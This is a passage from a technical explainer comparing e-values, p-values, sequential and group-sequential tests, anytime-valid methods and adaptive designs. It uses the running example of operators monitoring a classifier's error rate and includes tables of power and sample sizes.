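- If the e-value is 1/α when p ≤ α and 0 otherwise, both again reject in the same cases.
- If another conversion turns the p-value into an e-value, the e-value rejects less often. With 1/√p − 1, for example, an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of at most 1/441.
- If neither comes from the other, no general comparison is possible.

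Any test at a fixed level can therefore be written as an e-value test with the same power. The e-values people use in practice often have less power because they serve a different purpose.

### Power and growth

Suppose the operators use an e-value that equals 20 if a day's batch contains at least 10 errors, and 0 otherwise. At a true error rate of 20%, it has the same 56% power as the p-value, but it equals 0 on the other 44% of days, and a single 0 keeps the running product at 0 from then on. The likelihood ratio with factors 2 and 8/9 has less power on the first day, but it typically multiplies the evidence by about 9.2 a day, which gives a product of around 85 after two days.

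Ramdas and Wang call the expected logarithm of an e-value under the alternative its "e-power". The product of n e-values equals exp(n × their average logarithm), so over a long series the e-value with the highest e-power makes the product grow fastest. The all-or-nothing e-value has an e-power of minus infinity, although no e-value has more power for a single decision based on the error count with the same cutoff.

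### A smaller average and a larger maximum

Sequential tests can also need fewer observations than a fixed-size test. Ramdas and Wang compare the two on the earlier example of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time. The best fixed-size test with 5% error probabilities takes 280 tosses. Wald's sequential test updates the likelihood ratio after every toss, rejects fairness when the ratio reaches 20, and accepts fairness when it falls to 0.05.

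| True chance of heads | Average tosses, Wald's test | Tosses, fixed test | Chance of rejecting fairness, Wald / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 137.7 | 280 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 234.5 | 280 | about one half for both |
| 0.60 | 139.3 | 280 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| 0.65 | 76.1 | 280 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

At 0.55, the saving is small because the true value lies about halfway between the two hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall. Wald proved that when one of the two hypotheses is true, no other test with error probabilities as small has a lower average sample size.

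Wald's test stops early on a fair coin because it accepts the null at its lower boundary. Operators monitoring a classifier have to keep labelling, because one that is healthy today may fail next month. Without the lower boundary, the test still detects the 60% coin after about 150 tosses on average, but on a fair coin it usually runs forever.

For normal data with standard deviation 1, a one-sided fixed test needs about 10.8/δ² observations to detect a shift of δ in the mean with both error rates at 5%. For an open-ended likelihood-ratio test, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* derives an expected detection time of about log(1/α) divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per observation. That average is δ²/2 here, so at α = 0.05 the test needs about 6/δ² observations on average if it uses the correct δ. Much of the saving depends on requiring 95% power, since a fixed test with 80% power needs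 only about 6.2/δ².

Detection times vary widely between runs. In 200,000 simulated runs with a coin that landed heads 65% of the time, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* found a mean detection time of 68 tosses at threshold 20, with a standard deviation of 53. A sequential test therefore loses power if it has to finish within the fixed test's sample size. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025), with a normal mean of 0.3, a maximum of 100 observations and α = 0.05, the fixed test has 91% power. The sequential likelihood-ratio test has 79% power if the true mean is known, and 47% if the mean has to be estimated as the data arrive.

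*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports a similar loss of power, from 0.90 for a fixed test to 0.44 for a representative e-process. To match the fixed test's power, existing anytime-valid tests often need a maximum sample about twice as large. This is compatible with Wald's result, which concerns the average sample size, not the maximum.

### The price of not knowing the size of the change

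Operators rarely know how large a failure will be. A one-sided test of a normal mean can use the same p-value whatever the true shift is, but the best e-value depends on that shift. If the skeptic bets on a shift of d and the true shift is δ, the logarithm of the evidence grows by dδ − d²/2 per observation on average. Growth is fastest at d = δ and falls to zero at d = 2δ.

The operators can also average the likelihood ratios for many possible shifts, since a weighted average of e-processes is an e-process. The next table includes two such mixtures, whose weights follow a normal distribution centred at zero. The table shows roughly when the expected logarithm of the evidence reaches log 20.

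| Bet | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| The true shift δ | 6/δ² |
| Half the true shift, or 1.5 times it | 8/δ² |
| Twice the true shift | never |
| Mixture with standard deviation δ | 8/δ² |
| Mixture with standard deviation 10δ | 12/δ² |

The e-value from a single bet at twice the true shift doesn't tend to grow, while a mixture whose scale is ten times too large only doubles the number of observations needed. The mixtures also detect shifts in either direction. For open-ended monitoring, a broad mixture or an adaptive bet is usually worth the moderate number of extra observations.

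### A few planned looks

Group-sequential tests fall between a single look and constant monitoring, allowing a planned series of interim looks. An alpha-spending function divides the permitted false-rejection probability, α, among the looks. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes α as a budget, and the function determines how much of it researchers have spent once they have a given share of the planned data. With three looks and α = 0.05, they could spend a third of the budget at each look or save most of it for the last.

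These tests are stricter than an ordinary p-value but less strict than the union bound, because they account for how strongly the results at successive looks overlap. For three equally spaced looks at normal data and a two-sided level of 0.05, the p-value cutoff at each look is 0.0167 under the union bound and 0.022 under Pocock's method. O'Brien and Fleming's cutoffs are 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.045, so the final test is almost as powerful as one without interim looks. According to *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), these two methods and the more flexible spending functions of Lan and DeMets are still the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms.

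In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) compared an O'Brien–Fleming-type test with an e-process in simulated trials. Each trial had up to 200 patients per group, with a 30% recovery rate in the control group, and was tested at a one-sided level of 0.025. The e-process used the best betting fraction for the true effect.

| Recovery with treatment | Looks | Power, group-sequential | Power, e-process |
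|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 55% | 26% |
| 45% | 5 | 87% | 69% |
| 45% | 20 | 86% | 72% |
| 50% | 5 | 98% | 90% |

The e-process lost the most power where the effect was small. With a 45% recovery rate and 20 looks, both methods stopped after about 140 patients per group on average, so the e-process did not make up for its lower power by stopping sooner. Its false-rejection rate was 1.2%, about half of what the level allowed, because the trial ended after 200 patients.

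A poorly chosen betting fraction made the loss much worse. At the same recovery rate, power was 72% with the best fraction of 0.31, 59% with 0.5, and only 12% with 0.1. The false-rejection rate stayed below the limit in every case, so checking validity alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Following a fixed test as the data arrive

Much of this loss comes from how people usually construct e-processes, not from validity at all times. Koning and van Meer show how to turn any fixed-size test into an anytime-valid one that gives the same decision at the planned end. At each moment, they compute the probability that the fixed test will reject, given the data so far and assuming that the null is true. This probability starts at the test's false-rejection probability and ends at 1 or 0. Dividing it by its starting value gives a test martingale.

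For instance, the operators plan to label 50 messages and reject if at least 10 are errors. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of rejection is 0.0245 before any messages are labeled. If the first 25 messages contain 8 errors, rejection requires at least 2 more among the remaining 25, which has probability 0.73. The evidence is then 0.73/0.0245, or about 30.

In most cases, the operators still have to wait until the end for a full rejection at the planned level. In an example from Koning and van Meer, the probability of a final rejection exceeded 0.999 after 77 of 100 normal observations, but it could not reach 1 before the last one because an extreme final value could still change the result. Stochastic curtailment, a method from 1982, rejects as soon as this probability reaches a value γ. By Ville's inequality, this raises the false-rejection probability to at most its original value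 divided by γ. The classifier's test has a false-rejection probability of only 0.0245, and 0.05 is permitted, so the operators could stop and reject when the probability of a final rejection reaches 0.49.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* also predicts the fixed test's decision. In the comparison where the e-process had a power of 0.44, this method had a power of 0.91, slightly higher than the fixed test's. It typically needed a maximum sample only about 2% larger than the fixed test's.

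Both approaches require a planned sample size and a way to compute the probability of rejection under the null. If the fixed test fails to reject at the end, the evidence stays at 0. Operators who stop earlier can use the current probability of rejection under the null as the level of a new test. After 8 errors in 25 messages, for example, they could replace the remaining 25 messages with a new batch of any size and test it at level 0.73.

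### Changing the plan during a study

Clinical researchers have used this principle for more than 30 years in adaptive designs, which let them change the sample size or drop a treatment partway through a trial. They compute a conditional error A from the data so far. A lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value under the null is at most α. They may then analyze new data with any test whose false-rejection probability, given the earlier data, is at most A.

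Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that confirmatory adaptive designs are formally equivalent to tests based on sequential e-values. If a design has conditional error A after the first stage, then A/α is an e-value for that stage. The second-stage e-value is 1/A if the second-stage test rejects and 0 otherwise, so the product of the two is 1/α after a rejection. Conversely, an e-process with value M gives a conditional error of αM, capped at 1.

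The operators can use this equivalence when they know that a batch will be their last. After the first day, the e-value of 9.2 gives a conditional error of 0.05 × 9.2 = 0.46. They may therefore test the second day's batch at level 0.46, raising the alarm if it contains at least 6 errors. The batch contained 7, so this test would have triggered the alarm, whereas the running product fell to 7.4. The cutoff can be this lenient because a healthy classifier would rarely have produced such a high e-value on the first day. The operators must choose this test before seeing the second day's labels. If the batch had contained 5 errors or fewer, the evidence would have dropped to 0.

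Adaptive designs are usually built to use the whole permitted type I error rate, α. Tests based on e-values leave some of it unused, but they allow other options, such as choosing the level after seeing the data. Brannath and Fischer show that some of this loss is unavoidable. If an e-value exceeds 1/α with positive probability under the null, the test rejects a true null with probability below α. This is because an e-value's expected value under the null can be at most 1, and the excess above 1/α adds to that expected value without making rejection more likely.

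### Lower thresholds

When the operators know how the e-value behaves under the null, they can recover some of the unused error. With an error rate of exactly 10%, the worst case under the null, when the first day's e-value exceeds 20 it does so by enough, on average, to limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to about 0.039 instead of 0.05. Brannath and Fischer's improvement uses this gap. If the operators wait for the first 50 labels before looking, they can lower the threshold for the running product from 20 to about 14.4 at all later times and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They must fix the new threshold in advance, and it is valid only for this bet and this batch size.

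For a single planned look, the threshold can fall further, to 9.2, because a healthy classifier reaches that value with probability at most 0.0245. This test is the p-value test in another form. Ramdas and Wang also discuss lower thresholds for when only the shape of the e-value's distribution is known. For example, if its density never increases under the null, a threshold of 10 is enough for one look at α = 0.05.

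Randomization requires no knowledge of the distribution. When monitoring ends, the operators draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and reject if the final e-value is at least U/α. At α = 0.05, they reject a final value of 9.2 with probability 0.46. In Koning and van Meer's example with 100 normal observations, randomization at the end raised the power of the sequential test from 79% to 84%. But the operators may draw only once. If they can get another batch of labels, they can instead test it at level 0.46, which keeps the same error guarantee and bases the decision on data rather than a random number.

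### Choosing a method for three situations

For a single audit before release, a company that wants to show that its classifier's error rate is below 10% can fix the number of labels, test once and use a p-value. If the true rate is 5%, about 300 labels give 95% power. A permission test with the best bet needs about 179 on average, but this lower average saves nothing when the labels arrive as one batch. If they arrive one at a time and each is expensive, Wald's test with both boundaries is a better choice. For prediction sets at a fixed level, ranks are also better than the soft-rank e-value, which excludes fewer labels. An e-value is useful in an audit mainly if someone may want to extend the audit later or combine it with others.

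When there are only a few scheduled reviews, such as four quarterly ones, and a fixed end date, a group-sequential test is usually more powerful than an e-process. A spending function also allows the review dates to move, provided that the results do not influence them. If the results do lead to a change of plan, the conditional error gives the level for the remaining tests. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running an e-process alongside the group-sequential test as additional evidence. Operators should use only one of the two to decide whether to raise the alarm, because raising it when either crosses its threshold can make the false-alarm probability as high as the sum of the two levels.

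**Open-ended monitoring.** With no final look, a spending plan has to divide α among infinitely many looks. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) compared several such plans for testing whether data follow a given distribution. Using level α at every look produced too many false rejections, and so did using α/t at look t, because in both cases the levels add up to infinity. Levels of 6α/(π²t²) add up to α, but they soon become tiny, as they did for prediction sets, and the test had little power. Testing only after every tenth observation helped, but the power remained low. Several e-processes did much better, although some of them almost never detected a narrow gap in the distribution.

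The spending plans in that comparison did not account for the overlap between looks, so a better plan would lose less. It would still need a rule for an unlimited number of looks, which an e-process already provides. An e-process with a broad or adaptive bet is therefore the natural default for a monitor without an end date, with restarts to limit the delay after a long quiet period.
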